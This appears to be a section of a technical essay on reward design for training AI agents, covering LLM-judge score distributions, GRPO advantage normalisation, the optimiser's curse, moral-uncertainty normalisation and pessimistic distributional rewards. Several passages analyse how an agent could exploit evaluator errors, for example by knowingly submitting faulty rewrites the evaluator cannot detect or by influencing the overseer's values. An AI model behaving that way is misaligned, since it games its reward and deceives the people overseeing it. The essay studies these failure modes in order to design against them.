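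Much of the difference came from ties. The mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those pairs, the mean still picked the better answer about 70% of the time, so the judges' probabilities contained information that the mode left out.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring often made the problem worse. GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. The judge follows one line of argument before it writes a score, and it might follow a different one on another attempt. The mean score computed from the final probabilities therefore leaves out the doubt about which argument is right. To include that doubt, the principal would have to average over several separate attempts.

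In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested soft and hard scores on 30 dataset-judge pairs and five scoring scales. Soft scores matched human ratings better in most of the usable runs, although no single scale was always best. They also trained a small model to combine six judges. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 with only hard scores, 0.31 with only soft scores and 0.37 with both. The mean is therefore a better summary than the mode, but it leaves out some useful information.

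The same paper proves that the mean is the best single-number summary under squared error, provided that the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human scores. The mode is best only if the aim is to name the exact score as often as possible. However, the paper checks the calibration of its final combined scores, but not of the probabilities behind them, so a judge that gives a 9 a probability of 0.7 may not be right seven times in ten.

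Pooling judges helps less when their errors are correlated, and the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. If the judges are equally accurate, averaging all six leaves about 81% of the variance of a single judge's error, compared with 17% if their errors were independent.

Averaging also makes judges more consistent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23% of pairs conflicted under ordinary scoring and 15% under their method. The mean may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also uses a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. *TrustJudge* argues that expected scores preserve distinctions that discrete scores lose. This is true in many cases, but a score that is certain to be 6 and one that is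 equally likely to be 3 or 9 have the same expected value. In the basic case this loss is intended, because the two are worth the same on average.

All these experiments measure how well a score predicts human opinion. A score that predicts it well on ordinary answers can still reward the wrong thing after an agent has trained on it for thousands of steps. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses soft verdicts in training. Its reward for each criterion is the probability of a positive verdict divided by the combined probability of a positive and a negative one. The stated reason is that hard verdicts produce ties, which provide little training signal. The trained models scored up to 20.6 points higher than the untrained ones on a medical benchmark, but the system also revises its own criteria during training, so the gain can't be credited to soft verdicts alone.

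### Normalising rewards within a group

The training method in *SERPO* is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is popular for language models. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the procedure turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) gives the formula, which apart from a small stabilising constant is

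*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*.

Plain policy-gradient training weights each update by the reward. Because the update is linear in the reward, the noise in sampled scores cancels out over many updates, and training on sampled scores produces the same behaviour as training on expected scores. GRPO divides each score by a standard deviation that the score itself affects, so the noise may not cancel out.

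In a group of two, for example, the formula gives the higher reward an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, whatever the size of the gap. Suppose the group contains the plain answer and the rewrite with a 60% chance of being sound. With expected scores, the rewrite gets a reward of 5.8 and the plain answer gets 6, so the rewrite's advantage is always −1. With sampled scores, the rewrite's reward is 9 in 60% of cases, for an advantage of +1, and 1 in the other 40%, for an advantage of −1. Its average advantage is +0.2, so training makes the rewrite more common even though its expected score is lower.

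Larger groups weaken the effect. If half the answers in a group are plain and half are rewrites of this kind, the rewrites' average advantage is still about +0.03 in a group of eight, but it falls to about −0.01 in a group of sixteen, which is the correct sign. These figures follow from the formula alone, and real groups will be more varied. But they show that sampled and expected scores are not interchangeable under GRPO, and that sampling can favour gambles that usually succeed.

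A developer can restore the equivalence by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Using the expected score as the reward instead removes the sampling noise, but the division still magnifies small differences. In a group of two, expected scores of 6.01 and 6 produce the same advantages as 9 and 6. When all the answers are about equally good, the agent may learn from small quirks in the judge's probabilities, whereas hard scores would have tied and the agent would have learned nothing from that group.

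### The optimiser's curse

Errors that recur every time an answer is scored are more dangerous than noise that averages out. A judge that scores a confident tone too highly will overrate the same answer every time, and an agent that tries thousands of answers will find the ones the judge overrates most. In 2006 the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler called the general effect the optimiser's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is usually worse than its estimate, because overestimation helped it rank first.

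Suppose the true values of 100 answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's raw score for each answer is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The highest of the 100 raw scores averages about 3.5. The true value of the answer with that score averages about 1.8, so on average half of the score is error.

An evaluator that knows these distributions can correct for this. Since values and errors vary equally, its best estimate of the true value, called the posterior mean, is half the raw score. The top answer then gets an estimate of about 1.8, which is right on average. By the law of iterated expectations, picking the highest estimate adds no bias, because the choice depends only on scores already used to compute the estimates. The expected score therefore resists the optimiser's curse when it is a posterior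 mean of this kind rather than a raw score.

Halving every score doesn't change which answer wins, but the correction can when some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose the evaluator's errors have a variance of 0.25 for small changes and 3 for rewrites, while true values have a variance of 1 for both. The posterior mean is the raw score multiplied by the true variance and divided by the total variance. A small change with a raw score of 1.8 therefore has a posterior mean of 1.8/1.25, or 1.44, while a rewrite with a raw score of 3 has a posterior mean of 3/4, or 0.75. The small change now gets the higher reward, although the rewrite had the higher raw score. The rewrite's expected score is lower because its high raw score is weak evidence of quality, and it includes no separate penalty for uncertainty.

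The correction depends on what the evaluator believes about how true values are distributed across answers. If true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the evaluator assumes 1, it will still halve the raw scores when it should divide them by five. It then estimates the highest-scoring of 100 answers at about 1.4, when that answer is worth about 0.6. Training can cause this mistake because it changes which answers the evaluator sees. A rule calibrated on an untrained model's answers may be badly wrong for answers selected by a long search for high scores.

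Scoring errors are worse when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. A higher score always suggests better work when errors are normal, but when they are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score may mostly suggest a scoring error.

Suppose the values and errors are still normally distributed, but one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality. In a search over 100 answers, usually none triggers the flaw, and the winner's true value averages about 1.6. In a search over 10,000, several almost certainly do, and one of them wins. The winner's true value then averages about 1.1, which is worse than in the shorter search. Without the flaw, it would average about 2.7. A scale from 0 to 10 rules out errors of 20 points, but a flaw can still give a worthless answer a 10.

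Thomas Kwa and co-authors studied this problem in 2024 for language models trained with a KL penalty. They proved that when the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach ever higher true value. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference policy and achieving no more true value than it does. They called this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the concern is that future rewards might have heavy-tailed errors.

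A posterior mean could handle even the 20-point flaw if the evaluator accounted for it. A raw score of 22 would almost certainly include the flaw's 20 points. Subtracting them leaves 2, and halving that gives an estimate of 1. A raw score of 4 would get an estimate of 2, so it would correctly rank higher. But this requires accurate beliefs about rare errors, and an evaluator has the least data about those. If it has never encountered the flaw, it will give the output that scored 22 a very high expected score.

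### When the agent knows more than the evaluator

Now suppose the agent can tell which rewrites are faulty, perhaps because it noticed while writing that one function fails on empty files. The evaluator's probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, and seven in ten of the rewrites it evaluates are sound.

For a faulty rewrite, the expected-score reward is 6.6, although the agent knows that the work is worth 1. The plain answer would earn 6. So the agent hands in the rewrite in every case, and the principal gets 6.6 on average. Honest use of the agent's knowledge would mean giving the rewrite when it is sound and the plain answer when it isn't. The principal would then get

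*0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1*.

An agent that behaved this way would earn less (0.7 × 6.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.42). The derivation fails because *I* no longer includes everything in *K*. In the faulty case, the agent expects a reward of 6.6 and a true value of 1.

The evaluator can't fix this by keeping its probabilities up to date. If the agent withheld all its faulty rewrites, the evaluator would notice that the remaining ones were sound and raise the reward to 9, which would give the agent even more reason to submit a faulty one. If the agent submits only some of its faulty rewrites, the calibrated reward for a rewrite lies between 6.6 and 9, which is always more than the reward for the plain answer.

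Private knowledge can also make the agent too cautious. If the evaluator gives every rewrite an even chance of being sound, the reward for a rewrite is 5, and the agent sticks to the plain answer. The principal gets 6, but would average 7.5 if the agent, which can tell which half of its rewrites are sound, used only those.

In the example with 6.6, the principal does no worse than with an ignorant agent, but that may not last. Sound and faulty rewrites earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep writing sound ones. If faulty rewrites are easier to produce, training may lead the agent to write more of them. The principal's average would then fall from 6.6 towards 1, while the agent would keep earning 6.6 until the evaluator updated its probabilities.

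This can happen even if the agent is no better at programming than the evaluator. Over thousands of gradings in training, the agent may learn patterns in the evaluator's mistakes that the evaluator has never noticed. Arbital warns that even an overseer smarter than the agent would find it hard to produce an estimate the agent can't second-guess. One possible remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes and so use all of the agent's information, but Arbital adds that the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind works.

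Christiano's weaker aim applies here, which is that the agent should be unable to predict which of two equally rewarded actions the principal would prefer. If neither the agent nor the evaluator can tell a sound rewrite from a faulty one, the expected score meets this aim, and the evaluator's ignorance doesn't harm the agent's incentives. If only the agent can tell, the expected score fails the aim, because two rewrites with the same expected reward of 6.6 may be worth 9 and 1, and the agent knows which is which.

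Whether a reward meets the standard therefore depends on the agent as well as the evaluator. If the agent recognises none of its faulty rewrites, the principal can get at most 6.6. If the agent uses what it knows honestly, the principal could get 7.35 when it recognises half of them and 8.1 when it recognises all of them. With the expected-score reward, the principal gets at most 6.6 in each case, so the more the agent knows, the more the principal loses by using that reward.

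## What if the evaluator is unsure what counts as good?

The expected score is an average of true values, and an average makes sense only if all the values are on the same scale. Uncertainty about facts doesn't change the scale. In the speed-up example, the 9 for a sound rewrite and the 1 for a faulty one are both based on the same user's wishes. But when the evaluator is unsure what is good, each view of what is good has its own scale, and there may be no fact about how many units on one scale equal a unit on another.

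### Averages that depend on the unit

Suppose an assistant has to plan a user's free Saturday. Plan X is a day of paid work, and plan Y is a day with friends. The evaluator thinks two views of what is good for the user are equally likely. On the worldly view, X is better than Y by 10 units of welfare, and an extra dollar is worth 1 unit. On the unworldly view, Y is better than X by 1 unit, and an extra dollar is worth 0.01 units.

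| | Worldly view | Unworldly view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's lead in units of welfare | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| X's lead in dollars | 10 | −100 | −45 |

Measured in welfare, X wins by 4.5. Measured in dollars, Y wins by 45. Each view ranks the plans the same way in both rows, but converting to dollars multiplies the unworldly view's figures by 100 and leaves the worldly view's figures alone. In general, if view *i* has probability *pᵢ*, puts X ahead by *Δᵢ* and values the unit at *yᵢ*, then

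*X's average lead = Σ pᵢ Δᵢ / yᵢ*.

Changing the unit therefore affects the choice in the same way as changing the probabilities of the views. In this example, Y is chosen whenever a dollar is worth less than 0.1 on the unworldly view.

Now suppose the evaluator is sure that welfare is what matters and is unsure only how much welfare the plans and the dollar would bring this user. Welfare is then the right scale, and X is the better plan. The evaluator can still report the result in dollars by averaging welfare first and then converting. X leads by 4.5 units on average and a dollar brings 0.505 units on average, so X is ahead by about $8.90. An evaluator who is unsure what is good can't do this, because averaging first requires a scale that the views share. The welfare row is such a scale only if a unit of welfare matters equally on both views, and no fact about the user settles whether it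 does.

The example resembles the two-envelope problem, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another and a player picks one at random. Switching envelopes gains nothing on average. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the player is equally likely to gain or lose $10. But the other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as the player's own, which averages 1.25 times as much, so switching seems better. The same reasoning would then favour switching back. It fails because it uses the amount in the player's own envelope as the unit, and that amount differs between the two cases.

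Brian Tomasik describes a moral version of the envelope puzzle in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. They think it equally likely that all animals count equally and that an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human because it has fewer neurons. (Tomasik keeps this outdated neuron count for the example.) If the human's pain is the unit, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, more than the 1 for helping the human. If an elephant's pain is the unit, the same calculation favours the human. Counting in dollars resolves the original puzzle, but Tomasik argues that nothing resolves the moral one. Multiplying all of a view's values by 1,000 doesn't change what it recommends, so its numbers have no correct scale.

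Michael St. Jules partly disagrees in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). He argues that people should hold the value of human welfare fixed because they know it from their own experience. Doubts about how much elephants' welfare matters then become factual doubts about how closely their experiences resemble ours. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should choose the unit whose value it knows best. But St. Jules accepts that the problem also arises when comparing human goods. If a pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a frustrated desire, each is worth 1.25 times the other on average.

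### Christiano's yardstick

Christiano calls his fixed unit of value a yardstick, and he accepts that the choice of yardstick affects the agent's behaviour. If the yardstick is a dollar, the overseer asks how many dollars would make the user indifferent between two actions. Christiano also gives a more precise version, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. In this version, the overseer asks what chance of getting the better action instead of the worse one is worth a single dollar, and divides 1 by that chance. If a 2% chance of getting plan X instead of plan Y is worth a dollar, X is better than Y by 50 times the value of a dollar.

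He warns about worlds in which the overseer decides that dollars are worthless. Every decision is then worth a huge number of dollars, so the agent would mostly optimize for those worlds. Suppose the worldly view, on which X is better by $10, has a probability of 99%. The other 1% goes to an ascetic view on which Y is better by 1 unit and a dollar is worth 0.0001 units, which makes Y better by $10,000. Weighted by probability, the worldly view adds $9.90 to X's average lead and the ascetic view subtracts $100, so the agent learns to propose Y. An agent that could influence the overseer's values would also gain by making dollars seem worthless.

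Christiano therefore recommends a yardstick whose value is fairly stable across the possible views, such as a basket containing a minute of the user's time, 0.1% of the day's income and other goods. Suppose a minute is worth 1 unit on every view. A basket of one dollar and one minute is then worth 2 units on the worldly view and 1.01 on the unworldly view. In the original example, X wins by about 2 baskets, and a 1% chance of the ascetic view no longer makes much difference.

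A basket can still fail if one of its items is extremely valuable on some views. If a minute were worth 1,000 units on the worldly view, X's lead on that view would shrink to 0.01 baskets and Y would win easily. Christiano adds that the yardstick should be simple, that the overseer should understand its value well, and that a project should use the same one throughout. He also suggests that a common-sense judgment of a decision's importance may work better than any precisely defined basket.

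He hopes that most reasonable choices of unit will lead to similar behaviour. If they don't, he thinks developers need to reconsider how they are applying reinforcement learning. A developer could check this before training by scoring the same pairs of actions in several units. In the Saturday example, the check would reveal a problem, since X scores higher than Y in welfare and in the basket but lower in dollars.

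When one agent serves many users, the choice of yardstick also determines how much each user counts. Christiano asks which users' accents a speech recogniser would use its capacity to learn. Suppose Ann earns $500 a day and would pay $50 for a recogniser that understands her, while Ben earns $50 a day and would pay $5. If the yardstick is dollars, Ann's accent counts ten times as much as Ben's. If it is share of daily income, the two count equally, because each would give up a tenth of a day's pay. If it is time, and Ann would spend 30 minutes to get the improvement while Ben would spend 60, Ben's accent counts twice as much as Ann's. Tomasik notes that comparing moral views and comparing people's interests are mathematically the same problem, so a developer who chooses a yardstick to handle moral doubt has also chosen a policy on fairness between users.

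### Giving each view an equal say

Another approach is to calculate the unit from the views themselves. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord judge such rules by whether equally probable views have equal influence on decisions.

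They show how easily a common unit can favour one theory. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If the evaluator assumes that the two agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism assigns far larger differences in value in a world of billions, so it determines almost every choice. If the evaluator instead assumes that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice.

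Matching the best and worst options has a similar fault. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. The rule makes a lie as bad as those ten billion lives, so she is not allowed to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance by dividing each view's values by their standard deviation. They give two arguments. First, they measure a view's influence by how far its values are from complete indifference between the options. If distance has its ordinary geometric meaning, views with equal standard deviations have equal influence. Second, they argue that views should have equal voting power, meaning that a small increase in any view's probability should improve the expected outcome by the same amount, judged by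 that view's own standards. This also leads to equal variances. They present their conclusion as tentative because other definitions of distance or voting power lead to other rules.

The result depends on which options are used to calculate the variance. If only the Saturday decision is used, X and Y are two standard deviations apart on both views, so the plans tie at even odds, however much is at stake. Normalising each decision separately can also produce cycles, in which the rule picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore calculate the variance across all the decisions that might arise. If the standard deviation across those decisions is 20 units on the worldly view and 1 on the unworldly view, X's lead is 0.5 standard deviations and Y's is 1, so Y wins.

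They admit that people could rarely calculate this. A developer could use the training tasks as a substitute, but the reward for one answer would then depend on which other tasks were in the set. They also discuss the objection that fairness is owed to people and not to theories, so a view that treats most decisions as unimportant should have little influence over those decisions.

### Votes and bargains between views

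In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) turned two ways of giving moral views an equal say into training methods and tested them on versions of the trolley problem in small grid worlds. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can divert it towards a bystander. Their utilitarian view counts all harm, while their rule-based deontological view counts only harm the agent causes.

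In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each view and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. Each learner's votes are weighted by the probability of its view. With one trolley problem per episode, the action favored by the more probable view always won, however many people were on the track. Each learner spent its whole budget even when little was at stake. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the learners didn't know the stakes of the second in advance, they began to save votes for it.

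The second method, variance voting, uses each view's actual values, normalised, instead of strategic votes. The two methods differed most clearly when the agent had a third option, pushing a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. The table shows this case with ten people on the track, two on the side track and equal probability on each view.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
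|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian value, normalised | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological value, normalised | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average of the normalised values | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Diverting has the highest average, although it isn't the best option under either view. In the experiments, variance voting chose it when the two views had similar probabilities, while Nash voting almost never did.

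Under variance voting, an action that neither view would choose could still change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the two-option problem, worth −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one, and the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Suppose the number of people on the track ranges evenly from 1 to 10. With ten people there, the normalised utilitarian preference for diverting is 3.4 and the deontological preference for doing nothing is 2. Adding the doomsday action increases the utilitarian standard deviation so much that the preferences fall to 0.06 and 0.22, and the agent does nothing. A developer could delete an action that every view rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman found no obvious way to extend this to more complex cases.

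They trace the trade-off to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. No deterministic voting rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also ignore irrelevant options, unless a single view dictates every outcome. A fixed dollar scale avoids this problem because adding an option doesn't change the value of the others. But it requires comparing values across views, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

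The evaluator can also treat the views as parties to a bargain. Suppose two equally likely views disagree about two decisions. On one view, getting the first decision right is worth 10 units and getting the second right is worth 1. The other view reverses these values. If a coin settles each decision, the average result is worth 5.5 units on each view. If the evaluator instead follows each view on the decision to which it assigns 10 units, the result is worth 10 on each. The bargain is better by both views' standards, so it needs no common unit. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) discusses a version that gives each view a share of resources in proportion to its probability.

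According to *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023), bargaining seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism, in which a very improbable view controls decisions because its stakes are so high. This happened with the ascetic view when dollars were the unit of measurement. Their working paper still tentatively preferred the probability-weighted average, but the abstract of the published version calls it an open question whether bargaining or one form of that average is better. Bargaining has limited use for a model that gives one answer to one prompt, because there is little to trade unless the bargain covers many prompts at once.

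### Comparing two proposals

All these methods assume that each view supplies usable numbers. Christiano's pairwise comparisons, his answer to inconsistent overseers, need no absolute scores. The overseer's comparison *C(a, a′)* says how much better action *a* is than *a′*, and it has to be antisymmetric:

*C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)*.

Two agents propose actions *a* and *a′*. The first receives *C(a, a′)* and the second receives *C(a′, a)*, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. If the comparisons are consistent, meaning *C(a, a′)* always equals *V(a) − V(a′)*, each agent does best by proposing the action with the highest value. The overseer can usually carry out only one proposal and has to guess what the other would have led to, which makes the comparisons noisier.

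The game also has a solution when no action is best. Suppose three equally likely views rank a short, a detailed and a cautious answer as follows:

- short, detailed, cautious
- detailed, cautious, short
- cautious, short, detailed

Each view is consistent, but by two votes to one, short beats detailed, detailed beats cautious, and cautious beats short. An agent that always gave the short answer would lose to one that gave the cautious answer. At equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both agents give each answer a third of the time.

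Because the game is symmetric, each agent's average reward at equilibrium is zero, so no other action can beat the equilibrium mixture on average. If a rude answer ranked last under all three views, it would lose to every other answer and the agent would never give it. The agent therefore does nothing unambiguously worse than another option it could think of, which is the guarantee Christiano wants.

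Each of the three answers loses to one of the others, so the guarantee doesn't make any single answer the right one. The guarantee covers only options the agents can find. It also takes the comparisons as given, so if the overseer always prefers the longer of two answers, the equilibrium is to write the longest answer possible.

Researchers later applied this game to learning from human feedback. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle like the one above. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. They added a penalty to keep the policy close to a reference policy, and proved that their training procedure settles at the equilibrium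 of this penalised game instead of circling around it. They demonstrated the method on text summaries.

Gokul Swamy and colleagues simplified the procedure in 2024. Because the game is symmetric, one agent can play both sides. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the other attempts that it beats. In simulated control tasks, agents trained this way learned more efficiently than agents trained with a reward model, and the method handled cyclical preferences.

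These methods count wins, so they ignore how much is at stake, even when raters are honest. If 51% of raters slightly prefer an answer that the other 49% consider harmful, that answer wins. Asking raters how much better one answer is than the other would capture how much is at stake, but adding up their replies again requires a common scale.

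## How can a reward use the whole distribution of scores?

Even when scores share a common scale, a principal may want the reward to depend on more than the average score. For example, it could also depend on how badly an answer might turn out or how well the evaluator can judge it. Nearly all the distributional rewards researchers have proposed for this are pessimistic.

### Rules that look beyond the mean

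One pessimistic rule uses a low quantile of the scores as the reward. With the 5% quantile, the reward is the value that the evaluator is 95% sure the answer will reach. The rewrite in the speed-up example is worth 9 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, so its reward is 1. Its quantiles jump from 1 to 9 at the 30% mark, and near such a jump a small change in the evaluator's probabilities can move the reward by 8 points. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) changes more smoothly because it averages the worst part of the distribution. The worst half of the rewrite's distribution contains all the 1s and some of the 9s, and averages 4.2.

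Another rule subtracts a multiple *k* of the standard deviation from the mean. The rewrite's standard deviation is about 3.7, so its reward is 2.9 when *k* is 1. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use *k* = 0.4 to choose among candidate answers in *Diffusion Reward Models*, which would give the rewrite a reward of 5.1. The plain answer's scores have no spread, so its reward stays at 6, which is higher than the rewrite's whenever *k* is above 0.16.

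A developer can also train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and treat their scores as the distribution. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine these scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Using the lowest score protects the principal as long as at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate the answer, whereas a single faulty member can raise the average. But this much caution can reduce performance. The lowest score also depends on the size of the ensemble. If each member independently gives the rewrite a 9 with probability 0.7 and otherwise a 1, the lowest score is still 9 about 17% of the time with five members and 3% with ten.

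The exponential form comes from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024). The reward is the average of −exp(−λ*v*) over the possible values *v*. This function is steep at low values and flat at high ones, so a bad outcome lowers the reward by more than an equally large good outcome raises it. The function acts like a utility function that accounts for risk.

### The worst case over nearby beliefs

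These rules look like separate rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one idea. Suppose the evaluator's probabilities, *p*, may be somewhat wrong. An imaginary adversary can replace them with other probabilities, *q*, but pays β times the KL divergence of *q* from *p*. The reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

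*R = min over q of [mean(q) + β KL(q, p)]*,

where mean(*q*) is the average value of the answer under *q*.

With β = 2, the rewrite's total is 6.6 if the adversary changes nothing. If the adversary makes the hidden fault certain, the average value falls to 1, but the divergence penalty adds 2 × log(1/0.3), or 2.4, for a total of 3.4. The adversary can get a slightly lower total, 3.3, by raising the chance of a fault from 0.3 to 0.96, which gives an average value of 1.3 and a penalty of 2.0.

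The general solution takes two steps. Let *C* be the average of exp(−*v*/β) under the evaluator's own probabilities, and define a tilted distribution that shifts probability towards low values:

*t(v) = p(v) exp(−v/β) / C*.

Solving this for *p* and substituting it into the divergence gives

*mean(q) + β KL(q, p) = β KL(q, t) − β log C*.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing *q = t*, and the reward is

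*R = −β log E[exp(−v/β)]*.

This is Dorka's rule with λ = 1/β, converted back to the original units, so both rank single answers in the same order. (Hahami and colleagues describe Dorka's method as optimising low quantiles, but the formula is the exponential one.)

The parameter β controls how much the adversary can change the probabilities. When β is very large, the penalty for any change is too high, and the reward is the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest possible value, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score.

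For values of β in between, write *v* as the mean μ plus a deviation *d*, which averages zero. To second order, exp(−*d*/β) is 1 − *d*/β + *d*²/(2β²), and its average is 1 + σ²/(2β²), where σ² is the variance. Taking the logarithm gives

*R ≈ μ − σ²/(2β)*.

The variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used approximates the exponential form, with λ = 1/(2β), and is exact for a normal distribution. The rewrite's variance is 13.44, so at β = 2 the approximation gives 3.2, close to the exact 3.3. At β = 1 it gives −0.1, while the exact reward is 2.2 and the rewrite can't be worth less than 1. A strong variance penalty can therefore push the reward below the worst case. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few scores, with a typical error of about 71%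 for five members.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty that keeps the agent near its reference policy. This makes some sense, because a weaker penalty lets the agent move further towards answers that the evaluator misjudges, and the smaller β also makes the reward more cautious. They accept that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal. In some of their reinforcement-learning runs, Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.01, which would imply a λ of 50 with a shared β. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of many sampled answers, a λ of 0.5 worked best. The procedures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a hundredfold difference is a reason to set the two separately.

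The adversary can only reweight scores that the evaluator already considers possible, since any other change carries an infinite penalty. If the evaluator is certain that a worthless answer deserves a 10, its distribution has no spread, and every rule described here gives the answer a 10. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a condition for using their formula. Reward models usually learn from labels that treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. The researchers suggest keeping the stated confidence in each preference and training with a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities score best on average.

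### The optimistic version

The same paper also derives a reward with the signs reversed:

*R = β log E[exp(v/β)]*.

This reward rises with uncertainty. At β = 2, the rewrite would earn 8.3, more than its mean of 6.6.

The derivation treats training as Bayesian inference. A procedure draws answers from the reference policy and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(*v*/β). When the values are known, the kept answers follow the same distribution as the best policy under a KL penalty. When a value is uncertain, the chance of keeping the answer is proportional to the average of exp(*v*/β) over its possible values, which leads to the optimistic reward. In the example, if the procedure keeps every sound rewrite, it keeps 22% of plain answers and 2% of faulty rewrites. Overall it keeps 71% of rewrites, about 3.2 times the share for plain answers. Rewards of 8.3 for rewrites and 6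 for plain answers would shift the policy by the same ratio.

Optimism makes sense if someone learns each answer's value before deciding whether to keep it, because the principal can then mostly avoid the loss from a failed rewrite. Ordinary training has no such step. The agent learns to write rewrites in general, and users receive the faulty ones too. A principal who wants the highest average value, minus the KL penalty, should use the expected score instead of either version, because the penalty doesn't depend on the unknown value being averaged over.

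### What caution costs

The plain answer earns 6 under every rule, while the rewrite's reward varies widely.

| Reward rule | Reward for the rewrite | The agent learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic exponential form, β = 2 | 8.3 | the rewrite |
| Mean | 6.6 | the rewrite |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 5.1 | the plain answer |
| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | 4.2 | the plain answer |
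| Pessimistic exponential form, β = 2 | 3.3 | the plain answer |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 2 | 3.2 | the plain answer |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.9 | the plain answer |
| 5% quantile | 1 | the plain answer |
| Lowest possible value | 1 | the plain answer |

Under the pessimistic exponential form, the agent gives the plain answer when β is below about 12 and the rewrite when β is above that.

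If the evaluator is calibrated and the agent knows no more than the evaluator does, the principal loses an average of 0.6 per request under any rule that favours the plain answer. Risk aversion doesn't justify this loss if the scale of values already accounts for it. Pessimism helps when the evaluator's probabilities are too favourable, which here means that fewer than 62.5% of the rewrites it gives a 70% chance of being sound are sound. A pessimistic reward also gives the agent a reason to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty, honestly or not.

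### Leaving the caution to the agent

All these rules compress the distribution into one number before the agent sees it. The principal could instead give the agent the whole distribution, perhaps as a set of possible reward functions, and have it plan cautiously.

Using the whole distribution can change which plan an agent prefers when a task has several steps. Suppose the evaluator is unsure which of two reward functions is right. A plan's first step is worth 9 under reward function A and 1 under B, and its second step is worth 1 under A and 9 under B. If each step earns its worst-case value, the plan earns 2, and the agent would prefer two steps worth 3 each under both functions. An agent that has both functions can total the rewards under each one and find that the first plan is worth 10 either way.

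In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an agent that treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. The agent infers from this what the true objective might be, and plans cautiously in new situations. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses a planner with 100 sampled reward functions and compares two kinds of caution: planning for the worst of the 100, and subtracting a multiple of their variance.

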